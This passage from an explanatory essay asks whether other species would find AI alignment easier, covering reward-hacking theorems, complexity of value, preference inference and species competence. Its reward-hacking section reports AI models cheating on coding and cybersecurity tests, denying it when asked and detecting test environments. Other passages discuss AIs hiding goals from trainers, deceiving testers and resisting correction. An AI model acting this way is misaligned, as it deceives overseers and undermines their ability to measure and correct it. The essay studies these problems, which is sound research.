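bits of information about what the designer wants. Here p is the chance that a capable AI could bring about a particular outcome named in advance, taking whichever outcome has the best chance. D measures how far the threshold lies above the result of pursuing an arbitrary objective. The division by p is there because the designer doesn't know which good outcomes will turn out to be attainable, and so has to supply a long list of them. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for an advanced coding agent this could mean millions or billions of terabytes.

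The formula can give a much smaller number. If p is one in a million, the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective is worth about 0.01, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, less than a typical phone photograph. The huge figure depends on a further estimate that specifying even one safe outcome might take terabytes. The main theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good gives the machine no information about any other. A second version allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes and none between groups. Real learners generalize more freely than that, so the true requirement may be much lower. The theorem does establish that designers of any species must supply more information when they don't know what will be attainable.

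### How close a proxy has to be

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) asks when a proxy can be simpler than the true reward without ever being misleading. It calls a proxy unhackable if no change that improves the proxy can lower the true reward.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. The robot may ignore the kitchen, but switching to a higher-scoring cleaning plan never leaves the owner worse off. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the other two rooms clean.

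The robot in this example has only eight possible plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a machine can instead vary its behaviour continuously, for instance by changing how often it does one thing rather than another, the only unhackable proxies are those that give all behaviour the same score and those that rank all behaviour exactly as the true reward does.

The argument is geometric. Each way of behaving can be described by how often it leads to each action in each situation. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so a reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of possible behaviour, and moving in that direction increases the expected reward. If the proxy and the true reward point in even slightly different directions, some small step raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. When behaviour can vary continuously, the machine can take that step.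 The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, but it doesn't depend on who built the machine or what the rewards are for.

With a finite list of possible behaviours, a useful unhackable proxy exists, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identified and excluded. The same paper extends the impossibility result to machines that have a correct objective but a slightly wrong model of the world. If such a machine can vary its behaviour continuously, it will rank some worse plan above a better one, unless its model ranks all behaviour correctly or ranks all of it equally. A species that could write down its wishes perfectly would therefore still face a version of the problem.

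These results establish only that a misleading comparison exists, and it may involve behaviour that would never arise in training. Skalse and colleagues themselves say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less demanding standard, under which a machine hacks its reward only if optimizing the proxy leaves it doing worse on the true reward than the machine the developers started with. An imperfect proxy can meet that standard.

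### Reward hacking in practice

AI systems on Earth exploit their proxies, sometimes harmlessly. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which a reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention such creatures. OpenAI then used their outputs to train further models, and several came to mention goblins excessively.

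Many of the measurements come from programming, where an automatic test can stand in for a satisfied user. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format to a complete operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not a second set that combined the same features, as real use would. Every leading agent scored close to the maximum on the visible tests but lower on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Some of that gap may come from lack of skill, since a weak programmer also has trouble making features work together.

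More direct evidence comes from *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), in which nearly every model tried to get hold of the answers to hard problems instead of working them out, even though the researchers had hardened the test environment against this. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked.

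A model can cheat so often that its abilities become hard to measure. The evaluation group METR estimates the longest task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a human. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Telling a model not to cheat doesn't reliably help. According to MIRI, the rate of reward hacking on one task was 80% with the original instructions and 95% when the instructions told the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

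The rate of cheating varies widely between models, however. In December 2026 the safety firm Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios designed to tempt agents into cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

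The same theorems apply to both models, yet one cheated nearly eighty times as often as the other, so the mathematics leaves builders a lot of room to do well or badly. The low figure may not hold outside the test, because a test for cheating is itself a proxy. If developers train their models until they pass such tests, the extremal effect could appear in situations the tests don't cover. *Coding or Cheating?* also found that some models can detect that they are in a test environment, which makes it harder to infer how they behave outside one.

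### Ways out

The theorems suggest four ways to avoid the harm of optimizing a proxy: optimizing it less, correcting it along the way, having errors with thin tails, and making the proxy complete. A civilization has more control over some of these than over others.

Any civilization could choose to optimize less. With the heavy-tailed error in the table, a builder who picks at random from the top 10% does about thirty times as well as one who takes the best of a million. Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, some combination of proxy and level of optimization lets the machine do better than one acting in ignorance, however little information the designer can convey. The improvement may be small, and the law doesn't specify which level is right.

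*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where more optimization turns harmful, so developers of general-purpose AI should accept a fixed limit on optimization. A cautious developer can stop well short of that point without knowing exactly where it is. But it then gives up whatever further optimization would have brought, which is hard to do if a rival won't do the same.

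Designers can also keep correcting the objective, but this works only if the machine behaves in certain ways. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a designer who keeps updating the objective to cover whatever currently matters most can steadily improve the outcome if the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than the designer can react. If the machine also leaves the unmentioned attributes alone, the process converges on the best possible state. If it behaves as badly as its objective allows, the designer can do no better than switch it off at once. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that repairing a proxy with feedback can rule out hacking in the less demanding sense, which compares the machine with a reference machine.

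The condition about speed is one that depends on the species. A species that takes a year to notice and discuss a change needs a much slower machine than one that takes a minute. For every species, the machine must also let its makers keep correcting it, and a machine that has already acquired the wrong goals may have reasons to prevent this.

Whether errors have thin tails is largely a matter of luck. A builder can cap the score so that no single error counts for too much, but Kwa and colleagues point out that this causes problems when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. A trading program with a capped reward is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a bad one. A builder can also study its errors, but the ones that matter are so rare that it may never have seen any. The builder also needs luck in how the errors relate to the true value, because thin tails don't help if the largest errors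 all favour mediocre options.

If a proxy covered everything a species wants, a machine optimizing it would have nothing left out to sacrifice, although it could still go wrong because its model of the world was inaccurate. How hard such a proxy is to write depends on how easily the species can measure what it wants and on how many things it wants, which it can no longer reduce by the time it is building AI.

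## Whether every species' goals are hard to give to a machine

A species that wants an aligned AI has to convey its goals to the machine, either by stating them or by letting the machine infer them from how members of the species behave. It also has to make the machine pursue those goals, not merely know what they are. A species could find one of these tasks easy and another nearly impossible, though people often treat them all as the single task of specifying values. The moss species, for example, can state its goal in a sentence and still have no idea how to build a machine that pursues it.

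### Stating what one wants

Yudkowsky argues in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) that building a superintelligence that does good is possible, but not with a simple design. He bases this on a claim known as complexity of value. According to *Complexity of value* on Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, an AI's goals would have to contain a large amount of information if programmers had to finish them in advance and the AI could learn nothing more by observing people, and an AI with any short list of goals would do the wrong things. This claim goes further than the orthogonality thesis, because even if paperclip maximizers are possible, builders could easily avoid making one if good goals fitted on a page of code.

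The claim has three parts. The simplest is that people want many things that don't follow from any single rule. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. A machine given a shorter list could take away things people value. For example, someone might leave out freedom on the grounds that people want it because it makes them happy. A machine that pursued only happiness would then provide freedom only until it found a more effective method, such as creating a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness. The desire to survive can't replace the list either, because it explains much of what people do but not all of it, according to LessWrong's *complexity of value*.

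Each item on the list also involves unstated detail. In an example on Arbital, a programmer asks an AI for "worthwhile happiness". The AI proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more correction, a person living in a simulation. The programmer then has to explain that friendships should be with real people, which the AI could not have worked out from the earlier answers.

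A second part of the claim is that no elegant principle will compress all this detail. Arbital supports this by pointing out that most long strings of data have no short description. Fewer than one in 10²⁴ strings of 1,000 bytes can have a description of 990 bytes or less, because there are far fewer short strings than long ones. But this applies to strings picked at random, and human values came from a particular process. Arbital concedes that a fairly simple program might find human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories until one produced something like humanity. That program would need an absurd amount of computing power, and would create and discard billions of intelligent species. So the claim is really that no short description exists that builders could find and use by acceptable means.

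The remaining part is fragility. If 1,000 bytes describe worthwhile happiness exactly, an AI with 950 of them right might achieve none of its value rather than 95%. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* describes a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it spends the rest of time replaying one highly optimized experience. He also imagines a mind that makes real discoveries when nobody is conscious to enjoy them.

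It is less clear whether complex values are peculiar to humans. Yudkowsky thinks that boredom, at least in its human form, is an accident. He calls wanting novelty for its own sake "a particular algorithm that evolution coughed out". Nearly any agent needs to explore, but exploring is useful only up to a point. An agent with a million choices ahead of it might use a few thousand to try out alternatives and the rest to repeat the best one, so needing to explore doesn't have to make an agent dislike repetition.

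The way evolution produced that algorithm seems much less accidental. Natural selection favours animals that pass on their genes, but it could not give early humans that goal, because they had no concept of genes. It gave them separate drives for things like food, sex and company, which people now want for their own sake, even when they do nothing for reproduction. Any species that evolved by natural selection probably got its desires in much the same way, so most such species would likely have a long, untidy list of wants. The items would differ, although some might overlap. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky considers an alien species that has independently evolved sympathy, boredom and consciousness, and says "we might even want to be friends".

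A species that has edited its own desires, or one descended from single-purpose machines, could be an exception. Even they might hesitate to write their goal down permanently. A reader commenting on the Arbital entry argues that if every human were certain of wanting only diamonds, humanity would still be far from ready to commit irrevocably to one specification of that goal. The moss species would have to decide whether a plant with redesigned cells is still moss, and whether a thin layer over a whole planet is better than a deep bog on half of it.

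The complexity claim is about goals that builders write out in full. It doesn't cover a machine that learns what its makers want, and Yudkowsky himself recommended in 2011 that the AI learn human values in detail.

### Inferring it from behaviour

Learning from behaviour has a difficulty of its own, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, set out mathematically. What an agent does depends both on what it wants and on how it turns its wants into actions:

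behaviour = planner(wants)

The planner includes all of the agent's good sense and biases. An observer sees only the agent's behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the goals from it.

Suppose an alien tends its moss on ordinary days and bets some of it at bad odds on festival days. The table lists four interpretations that fit this behaviour perfectly.

| What the alien wants | How it chooses | What a machine serving those wants would do |
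|---|---|---|
| As much moss as possible | Sensibly, except that it overrates its luck on festival days | Talk it out of betting |
| To tend moss on ordinary days and bet on festival days | It does whatever it wants most at that moment | Help it to bet |
| To avoid doing exactly those things | It does whatever it wants least at that moment | Stop it from doing either |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | Nothing in particular |

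Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any wants are compatible with any behaviour, because any wants can be paired with a planner that ignores them and always produces that behaviour. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. The machine can't solve the problem by acting cautiously either. Whatever it does, there is some set of wants, consistent with everything it has seen, for which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible for any machine.

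Scientists also often have many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a reading's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that choosing the simplest leads to wrong readings. A program that describes the alien as wanting nothing is hardly longer than one that describes only its behaviour. The sensible reading must also specify when the alien overrates its luck, and by how much. For humans such details seem endless. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

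Simplicity also fails to separate a set of wants from its opposite. Suppose the sensible reading is changed by putting a minus sign in front of both the wants and the planner. The alien now wants as little moss as possible, but plans so perversely that it acts just as a slightly unlucky moss-lover would. This reading is only a few symbols longer than the sensible one.

These results depend on writing the programs in a reasonable language, since one could invent a language that expresses the sensible reading in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann give qualitative arguments that sensible readings are longer than degenerate ones, but this is a conjecture.

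People nevertheless judge each other's motives constantly, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they cannot have learned from observation alone. Other social species presumably have such assumptions too, but they are hard to pass on to a machine that doesn't share them. Humans can't easily write theirs down, and their judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and individuals and can change after some argument. Asking an alien what it wants is sensible, but speech is behaviour too, so the machine still has to assume something about when the alien is lying or mistaken about itself.

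A more consistent species would escape some of this difficulty. If the alien always takes the best option available and the machine knows it, the machine has to consider only one account of how the alien's goals produce its actions. The machine still can't tell the scale on which the alien values things, but that is harmless, and it can settle the other remaining details by watching the alien in enough different environments. But the machine can't discover from behaviour that the alien is rational, because a perfectly rational alien acts exactly like one that has the opposite goals and always picks the worst option for achieving them.

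To infer an alien's goals from its behaviour, the machine also needs information about what the alien believes. An alien that plans flawlessly but wrongly thinks moss thrives in salt water may put moss there to help it grow, and will look as though it wants to kill the moss. Economists who infer people's preferences often assume that beliefs match the true probabilities, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a strong assumption. The paper adds that experiments can help by showing how people's behaviour changes in a new environment.

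Perfect consistency even has a drawback, because some kinds of mistake are informative. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that improves until, on average, it loses almost nothing compared with the best choices. In general, an observer of such an agent can learn which action it prefers in each situation, but not how it ranks the others. An agent that makes mistakes at random, and makes costly ones less often, reveals more. On the standard model of such an agent,

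odds of choosing A over B = e^(value of A − value of B)

If the alien picks moss over ferns 73% of the time, moss is worth about 1 unit more to it. If it picks moss 95% of the time, the difference is about 3 units. An alien that always picks moss shows that it prefers moss, but not by how much, and the machine would need that information before taking risks on its behalf. Even noisy choices don't fully determine the alien's rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that some changes to an agent's rewards leave its behaviour unchanged, as when a penalty for putting down a tool cancels a bonus for picking it up.

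Logically, a machine cannot infer any species' goals from behaviour alone, so every civilization faces the need for some further assumption. How many assumptions the machine needs depends on the species. The species whose goals are easiest to infer would be one that errs in a simple way its machines know about. Humans are not like that, but other species might be.

### Making a machine care

In 2014 Bostrom described an AI whose final goal is to make people happy, and which achieves it in some horrible way. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", he wrote, but it would do it anyway. The essay *varieties of doom* objects that AIs will probably understand what people mean by their goals before they are superintelligent. Current language models mostly do already, and they learned it from human writing and feedback, without anyone settling the theory of inference first.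 A species that leaves a large written record could presumably teach its machines in the same way, though it would still have to make them act on what they know.

One forum commenter guesses that somewhere from half to most of the alignment problem is getting an AI to care about any nontrivial goal in the outside world, such as maximizing the number of diamond atoms. Most of this work would remain if the makers were aliens, or chimpanzees, to the extent that chimpanzees have goals. The commenter thinks that builders don't need to write out their ethics any more than they need to write out quantum mechanics, because a superintelligent AI can learn both, but that they do need to make it care about whatever they care about. On this view, someone who knew how to build a true paperclip maximizer would have solved much of alignment.

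Diamond is a good test case because it is simple to describe as carbon atoms, each bonded to four others. But the makers of a machine meant to produce diamond would still have to train it on a proxy, such as an instrument's readings. A machine whose goal is diamond, one whose goal is high readings, and one hiding a different goal until it can act on it could all behave identically while the trainers are checking, so the trainers would accept any of them.

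The description may also stop working as the machine learns more, as happened with phlogiston. If the machine first models atoms as tiny solid balls and later adopts quantum mechanics, something has to determine what counts as carbon in the new theory. Researchers call this the ontology identification problem, and it arises for any goal about the world.

How much a simple goal helps depends on how much of the difficulty lies in making the machine care. On the invented scale from 0 to 100, suppose the difficulty is 60 for a species with human-like goals. If half of that lies in making the machine care, a species that wants only diamonds still faces a difficulty of at least 30. If species' competence is spread evenly across the scale, the failure rate could fall from 60% to as low as 30%, a large improvement. Simple goals help little only if making the machine care is nearly the whole problem.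 The comment includes no measurement that would settle this, and it is hard to think of one. It also leaves out that simple goals tend to be easier to measure, so a proxy for them can be more accurate.

A more serious objection is that alignment may not require a machine that maximizes anything. Nobody has built a machine that reliably maximizes one fixed quantity in the outside world. A machine that makes diamonds when asked and stops when told might serve the diamond-lovers well enough.

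### Makers who can't understand the options

A machine that does as it is told is useful only to makers who can give it sensible instructions. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines makers who are unable to give such instructions. He supposes that ants have somehow aligned humans with themselves, and describes the results in seven short memoirs by the humans. He assumes the alignment works technically and asks whether it would satisfy the ants.

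In one memoir, humans who perform only tasks that ants understand build bridges and spear anteaters. They never study disease, so they don't know what to do when an infection kills colony after colony. In another, the humans take satisfaction in killing anteaters and are free to plan ahead. They set up huge anteater farms and release the animals next to the ants so they have more to kill. This is an ordinary proxy failure, except that the ants could not have foreseen it or understood an explanation afterwards.

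Tighter restrictions on the humans prevent the farms, but the ants then lose most of the benefit of human help. If the humans may only provide information, they can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infection to them. If they may take only actions that ants would recognize, they can steer a sick ant away from the nest but can't develop a drug against the fungus. In a grander memoir, the humans may do anything except alter the ant hill, and they cover Mars and many other planets with laboratories for protecting it. The ants are safe, but they never get to consider living in a slightly different hill on another planet.

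In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question has a meaningful answer, because ants that understood relativity would have to be different from real ants. If he is right, there is no definite answer to what some makers would want on reflection, so their AI can't be clearly aligned or clearly misaligned.

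The ants get into trouble because the humans are so far ahead of them, not because their wants are complicated. Ants presumably want much simpler things than humans do. For a species that builds a machine, the size of the gap depends on which machine it builds. Conitzer admits that the analogy fails if superintelligent AI understands little that humans couldn't learn with effort and help. He finds it hard to be confident of this, and suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what people can comprehend. The analogy also leaves out species that enhance their own minds. A species that improved itself along with its machines might never be in the ants' position, and neither would one that stopped at machines it could still understand.

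### Whether different minds form the same concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed, offers more hope for nearly every part of this problem. It proposes that the world is structured so that the same concepts are useful to almost any mind. A tree contains an enormous number of atoms, but a few facts about its size, kind and health predict most of what it will do. Any mind that has to deal with trees should therefore arrive at something like the concept of a tree. If this holds for most of what a species cares about, its machines will learn the right concepts without anyone defining them.

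Some evidence comes from comparing neural networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) compared which items different networks represent as similar. More capable vision networks matched each other more closely, and better language models matched vision networks more closely, even though the language models learned from text and the vision networks from images. On a scale from 0 to 1, however, the match between language and vision reached only about 0.16, and the paper left open whether that is high. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha and colleagues (2025) translated one text model's internal codes into another's without any matched examples, which would hardly be possible if the two models organized their material in unrelated ways.

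These networks are much less independent of each other than civilizations would be, because humans designed them all and trained them on text and pictures that humans made. Researchers who look inside AI systems also often find concepts that humans can recognize, but as Carlsmith notes, this evidence has serious selection effects, since a concept that nobody can recognize is easy to miss.

The hypothesis is also more plausible for facts than for values. Diamond is probably a natural concept across the universe, but worthwhile happiness may not be. According to Arbital, learning about the world has a simple core, which is roughly to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, and a mind that has grasped it can learn about unfamiliar subjects. If values have no such core, an AI that gives good answers to a varied set of moral problems may still get the next one wrong.

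But an AI can learn its makers' values from its makers, or at least from their records, even if those values don't follow from the laws of nature. An AI built by the moss species would need to predict that species, and would therefore have good reason to learn what the species approves of, among other regularities. So the hypothesis, if true, would make goals easier to state and infer for any species whose AI gets plenty of data about it.

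Understanding a species' goals wouldn't by itself make a machine care about them, although Carlsmith thinks it helps. Language models acquire concepts like honesty and helpfulness early in training, before developers do much to shape their behaviour, so their motives are more likely to form around those concepts. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not shape their motives around it.

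### Whether close is good enough

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that present methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives, which happen to yield the behaviour that trainers reward but will lead to catastrophe once the AIs are much more powerful. Carlsmith, in an essay on the book, finds it plausible that the drives will be strange, and accepts that an AI optimizing extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term goals would create a future roughly worthless to humans. But he thinks builders need an AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power, not one whose long-term goals they would be happy to see it optimize that hard. He thinks the motives of the AI they need can be somewhat wrong without disaster.

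His example is a pair of AIs, one that cares about honesty and one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. If honesty helps keep the first AI from going rogue, schmonesty may well do the same for the second, since it only has to agree with honesty in the dangerous situations that the AI actually meets. Two honest people probably also disagree about some far-fetched cases, and their friends don't take this as a sign that one of them is about to lie.

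Carlsmith compares this to recognizing cats. An image classifier can reliably sort new photographs of cats, even though odd patterns that wouldn't fool a human can fool it. Producing the most cat-like image possible tests the concept harder, because the search finds the images the classifier misjudges most. Carlsmith thinks a rule against lying works more like sorting. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action possible.

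The book argues that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it could always do slightly better "by using up a little more matter and energy". Carlsmith replies that an AI could want more without trying to take over, because its aversion to certain actions, or to the risk of failing, could outweigh the gain. The exception is an AI so dominant that it would lose almost nothing by taking over.

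In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations radically unlike its training, simply because it is more intelligent and has more options, so its good behaviour on familiar cases would be little reassurance. Carlsmith thinks developers might avoid so large a jump by making an AI more capable only while it has no dangerous options, then training and testing it at its new level. The AI would still have to move from safe situations to dangerous ones at some point, and an AI that was deceiving its testers could pass every test before then. Yudkowsky has since added that present technology is too crude to produce a near miss. He expects an AI to learn goals that look roughly right in training but that, when maximised, lead to outcomes far from anything its makers hoped for.

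Carlsmith is right that an imperfect motive need not be catastrophic, and that nobody has given a detailed argument that willingness to follow instructions is as fragile as long-term goals. But the cat comparison has a weakness, because nothing inside an image classifier is looking for pictures that will fool it. An AI that pursues a long-term goal under a rule against lying has a reason to look for plans that break the spirit of the rule but not the rule itself, and the better it plans, the more of them it will find. Carlsmith discusses this problem and correctly points out that it would also arise for an AI with a perfectly human concept of honesty, so getting the concepts right would not be enough either. He calls it "an extremely scary situation" if present methods produce strange drives by default.

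On both sides' views, the complexity of a species' goals has little effect on how hard alignment is. If Carlsmith is right, the moss species and humanity need to give their machines much the same disposition, to follow instructions and not seek power, even though one wants moss and the other wants everything on Frankena's list. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the trouble comes from growing minds by training, and any species that did so would have it, however simple its wants. The concepts a species has had reason to develop may matter more. Members of a species whose skin changed colour whenever they lied would have had little practice at catching liars, and might not realise that a machine could deceive them.

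## Whether other species would be more capable or better coordinated than humans

If a species' goals make little difference to how hard alignment is, its chances depend mostly on its competence. Soares's hunch is that most species succeed. He suspects that alignment is "hard but not that hard", and that a fair number of species are smarter, more coherent in their thinking or better coordinated than humans by the time they reach the human level of technology. A species with a hive mind, for instance, would probably have an easier time because it wouldn't need to rush. He would be inclined to put the failure rate below a third, except that humans, the only technological species anyone has seen, appear determined to destroy themselves.

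Much depends on whether a species needs only one of these advantages or all of them. Suppose a third of species are much smarter than humans, a third are much more coherent and a third are much better coordinated, and these advantages are independent of each other. Then about 70% of species have at least one advantage, but only about 4% have all three. Most species therefore succeed if any one advantage is enough, as Soares expects, but nearly all fail if they need all three. The argument rests mainly on the premise that the problem is "not that hard", which implies that its difficulty is only a little beyond human competence. The theorems about proxies and inferred goals don't settle whether that is true.

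The advantages also help in different ways. Coherence makes a species' goals easier for its machines to infer. Greater intelligence should speed up both alignment research and the building of powerful machines, so a more intelligent species might just meet the problem earlier in its history. Coordination helps most directly, because it lets a species slow down AI development. Soares's remedy for humans relies on coordination. According to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), he wants humanity to stop developing advanced AI, for example by shutting down the research.

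### How intelligent a species is when it starts

Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014; passage reproduced on organism.earth) that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He thinks humans filled that niche because they got there first, not because they are especially suited to it.

This helps Soares less than it first seems to. If humans were only just intelligent enough to start a civilization, other species that started one should be at least as intelligent, but the usual reasoning behind the remark applies to them too. The blogger bternarytau (2018) points out that evolution has been improving primate intelligence for about five million years, while farming began only about 12,000 years ago, a quarter of one percent of that time. A less intelligent ancestor that could have started a civilization would have done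 so, and a period as long as recorded history would have passed before evolution made its descendants noticeably more intelligent. If culture also outpaces genes elsewhere, other species would start civilizations as soon as they were able and reach AI with almost the same brains they had at the start, so few would be much more intelligent than the threshold requires.

However, intelligence may have had little to do with when human civilization began. *How minimal is our intelligence?*, a forum essay, attributes the timing to climate, crops and diet. Cities need food that people can store for years, which favours grains, and the climate suited grain farming only after the last glacial period ended about 12,000 years ago. An earlier warm period, from 130,000 to 110,000 years ago, passed without farming. The essay's explanation is that humans then still depended on fish for a fatty acid that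 growing brains need, which tied them to the lakes and rivers of central Africa. They acquired a gene for making the fatty acid from other foods about 80,000 years ago. The essay concludes that people living 100,000 years ago would not have developed civilization much sooner even with all of today's genes for intelligence. Climate would also explain why people in the Middle East, Mexico and several other places took up farming within a few thousand years of each other without contact, since it is unlikely that they all became cleverer at once.

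A delay of this length makes little difference for humans, because 100,000 years is short compared with the seven million or so since their ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Elsewhere the delay could be much longer. An intelligent species that lived under water couldn't light a fire, and on a planet with an unstable climate, farming might be impossible for ten million years. If intelligence stayed useful in the meantime, such a species could be far above the threshold by the time it built its first city. So how much technological species differ in intelligence depends partly on how long factors other than intelligence delay their technology.

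The threshold may not be sharp either. Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution, argues that culture and genes have shaped each other for more than a million years (Harvard Magazine, 2023). He rejects the older view that humans stopped evolving about 50,000 years ago and culture took over. On his view, natural selection favoured brains good at learning from other people, so culture helped produce the intelligence that later made farming possible. Another species might have spent much more or much less time evolving this way before it began farming. 12,000 years would still be too short for large changes, but it is less obvious that every species would start farming with the same abilities.

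Intelligence could also have an upper limit. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* discusses whether physics caps the intelligence of any brain made of neurons, and Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, holds that no species gets smarter than humans. If he is right, a species that waited ten million years would gain little intelligence from the wait. Soares's guess is about what species are like when they reach the human level of technology, but a species could still take much longer than humans to get from farming to AI, or alter its own brains along the way.

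The more important weakness in the threshold argument is that it covers only the ability to start a civilization. Starting one takes enough intelligence to grow crops and pass on knowledge, but it doesn't obviously take the caution to leave a profitable AI system switched off. If caution plays no part in reaching the threshold, the species that reach it will vary widely in caution, and without further evidence the natural guess is that about half are more cautious than humans.

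Building AI probably also requires a species to cooperate on a fairly large scale. Making computer chips takes mines, factories and laboratories, and a species whose members could work only with their close relatives would be unlikely to manage it. Humans may be close to the minimum here as well, in which case most AI-building species would be better at cooperating. But making chips mainly requires the kind of cooperation found in trade, where each side gains from every exchange. Holding back a dangerous technology requires rivals to give something up and trust each other to do the same, and a species that is excellent at trade might still be very bad at this.

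### What a hive would gain

A hive could be a single mind spread over many bodies or, like every hive on Earth, a colony of separate animals that cooperate unusually well.

Some ants form supercolonies, networks of nests whose workers don't fight each other. *Undesirable dispersal via a river pathway of a single Argentine ant supercolony* describes tests in which researchers put two groups of five ants together. Ants from different parts of the Japanese city of Nara showed no hostility to each other, but they were extremely hostile to ants from three other supercolonies. According to *The underdog invader*, a single supercolony of big-headed ants in north-eastern Australia stretches for up to 3,000 km.

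Cooperation among Argentine ants stops abruptly at the border of their supercolony. *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles* reports that ants at these borders fight more fiercely than ants from distant places do when they first meet, because earlier fights have made them more aggressive. An intelligent species like this might have only a few AI projects, each highly disciplined and run by a colony that had long been at war with its neighbours.

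One colony might take over the whole planet, but kin selection makes it hard for such a colony to last. By a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed, natural selection favours helping another animal when

relatedness × benefit to the other > cost to the helper

Relatedness between full siblings is typically one half, so selection favours helping a sibling if the sibling gains more than twice as much reproductive success as the helper loses. At a relatedness of zero, selection never favours helping. Supercolonies have many queens and exchange workers freely between nests, so nestmates can end up almost unrelated. *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva* found that relatedness was between 0.29 and 0.86 in the ant's native range, but no different from zero in its invaded range in the United States. *Genetic clusters and sex-biased gene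 flow in a unicolonial Formica ant* explains that when relatedness is this low, selection should favour selfish females that become queens instead of working.

For this reason some biologists suspect that the supercolony is an evolutionary dead end. Some ant populations live this way, but no entire species does. The genetic pattern has exceptions. *Societies Drifting Apart?* reports that workers in yellow crazy ant supercolonies are closely related, which makes selfish behaviour less likely to evolve. *Limited dispersal and an unexpected aggression pattern in a native supercolonial ant* notes that highly cooperative groups, across all forms of life, are usually families.

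Even if unselfishness is an evolutionary dead end, it might last long enough to affect how a species develops AI. Selfishness would take many generations to spread, and humans went from the first farms to AI in about 12,000 years. But the species would also need to become intelligent, which presumably takes millions of years, and the peaceful period would have to coincide with its development of technology.

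Insect colonies also have internal conflicts. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* lists fighting, egg-eating and the killing of mothers, although workers in many species police each other's attempts to breed. A honey bee colony is one of the most cooperative groups in nature, but *Contextual organismality* describes how it begins with potential queens fighting to the death until one is left. A species like this could be peaceful almost all the time but most violent when deciding who will rule, and its members may see building the first superintelligent AI as a way of deciding that.

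A true hive mind would have none of these problems. Soares thinks that because AI is software and hard to contain, humans first have to solve a limited version of alignment, in which they get one of the first very capable AIs to stop others from spreading. A planet with only one mind could skip this step and take as long as it liked to solve the full problem. It would also have little reason to hurry because of distant rivals. Soares expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light-years away, so a thousand-year delay is at most one part in 100,000 of the time a signal or ship would take to arrive.

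But a hive mind might rush even if it didn't need to, because it was bored, curious or mortal. It would also have nobody to point out its mistakes. Human researchers find many errors in each other's work partly because they are rivals, whereas if a hive mind were wrong about its AI, every part of it would share the mistake.

### What a race does to safety

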